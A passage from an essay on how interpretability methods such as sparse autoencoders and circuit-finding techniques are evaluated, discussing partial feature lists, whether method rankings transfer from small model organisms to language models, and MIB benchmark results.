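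It is less certain that the autoencoders themselves were at fault. They had learned to reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but the tests were on the outputs of single attention heads. To apply the autoencoders to a head, Venhoff and colleagues selected the active columns that pointed in roughly the same direction as the head's output and fitted new coefficients. This conversion could have caused some of the failures. It is less likely to be the main cause, because their results on GPT-2 Small were similar to those of Makelov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders for each location.

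SAGE also filters the places it tests, using attribution patching. Venhoff and colleagues dropped any group of connections whose effect on the answer was below 60% of the average, and they note that the approach can only be as good as this technique. A high score for the supervised dictionary therefore applies to places where attribution patching had already found a large effect.

### When a partial list is enough

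Tan suggests that a subset of important features might be enough for a good model organism. Whether it is enough depends on what people want to use the method for.

Researchers who want to know whether a method can find the feature "White is in check" need only a model that represents that feature. They can also reasonably compare methods on a partial list of features if the conditions given earlier for a valid ranking hold.

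A short list can even be nearly complete for one behaviour. GPT-2 Small must represent a vast number of things besides two names and their order. But when the model still does the task after vectors for those three attributes replace the activations at the relevant places, the list includes nearly everything the task needs from those places. Tan's reply is most convincing here, because researchers can test whether the subset is sufficient.

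It is harder to estimate what share of all the model's features a method finds. The listed features would have to be a fair sample of M, and a list of important features almost certainly isn't one. People list what they can name, and the features they consider important may be unusually common or easy to read.

Enumerative safety needs a method that finds every feature, and testing a method on a partial list of features cannot show that it does. Suppose researchers could somehow draw 100 features at random from M, and the method found them all. A method that misses 3% of features, or 30,000 in a model with a million, would pass this test about one time in 20, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05.

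### From a small organism to a language model

Tan worried that results from games might not carry over to language models, and that even in a language task, the features researchers define may not be the ones the model uses. Results could carry over in two ways. A method may score similarly on a language model, or its score may change while its rank among other methods stays the same.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) examines whether a tool built for one model works on another when a learned mapping between their activations is used to transfer it. It tests three tools on 110 pairs of models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters, and bounds a tool's error by how much of the tool is not covered by the data used to learn the mapping. A tool could transfer this way even if the ranking of methods for finding such tools did not.

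To test whether a ranking transfers, researchers would rank the same methods on small organisms and on language models and compare the orders. They would need a fair number of methods, because two rankings of three methods will match by chance one time in six, while two rankings of five will match only one time in 120. They would also need several organisms, since Szablewski and colleagues found that the way researchers train an organism strongly affects how readable it is. They would also need a trustworthy measure of how well each method works on the language models.

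Finding a reliable measure of quality is a serious problem for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tests some of the usual language-model measures by recreating them on artificial activations, where the true quality of 35 trained autoencoders is known. One measure, spurious correlation removal, deletes the columns linked to an irrelevant concept and checks whether a biased classifier becomes less biased. At its standard setting, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 autoencoders. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few columns, did better. With 16 columns, its correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the kind of concept.

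The measures also disagree on a real language model. In the audit, the average correlation between the measures' rankings of four very different autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B was 0.44. For four similar autoencoders it was 0.08, which is almost no agreement. An artificial benchmark that ranks several similar designs therefore has no settled ranking on language models to predict.

Circuit-finding methods allow a more direct comparison. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to perform the Mary and John task with a known circuit, following Gupta and colleagues. They scored each method by how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest (AUROC). Language models have no known circuit to check against, so there they kept only the connections a method rated most important, replaced the values on the others with values from a different prompt, and measured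 how far the behaviour departed from the full model's. The score is this distance averaged over many circuit sizes, and zero is ideal.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, values from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
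| The same, with gradients averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching swaps one connection at a time and records the effect. It was the best method on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of this inconsistency.

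The published scores cover ten methods besides random choice. The rank correlation between scores on the known circuit and scores on GPT-2 Small is about zero, and between the known circuit and Qwen it is 0.65. Without exact patching, these correlations become 0.35 and 0.58, and the correlation between the two language models is 0.89. So the ranking on the known circuit predicted the rankings on the language models only moderately well, and much less well than the ranking on one language model predicted the ranking on the other.

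Some of the disagreement may come from the scores. The behavioural test uses values from another prompt, which favours methods that do the same. On the known circuit, where the score has no such bias, attribution patching did slightly better with average values. Researchers would have to compare the methods on both networks with the behavioural test to separate the effect of the network from that of the score.

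Someone who used the known circuit only to choose one good method would have done well on this task. The method that scored best on that circuit, attribution patching with gradients averaged over several activations, was within 0.01 of the best score on all four language models tested. It did less well on a different task, easy science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where its distance was 0.30, compared with 0.11 for two closely related methods.

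An autoencoder design could also beat every other design on a chess model and still be less useful than no autoencoder at all for changing a language model's answers. In another part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested whether swapping selected features changed a model's answer as predicted. On easy science questions in Gemma 2 2B, swapping the features selected for the answer worked 70% of the time with autoencoder columns and 82% with the model's raw activation dimensions, averaged over layers.

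*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes testing interpretation methods on at least dozens of diverse tasks before relying on them in new settings. It counts tests with a known answer as one part of the evidence. MIB covers four tasks, and its network with a known circuit performs only one of them.
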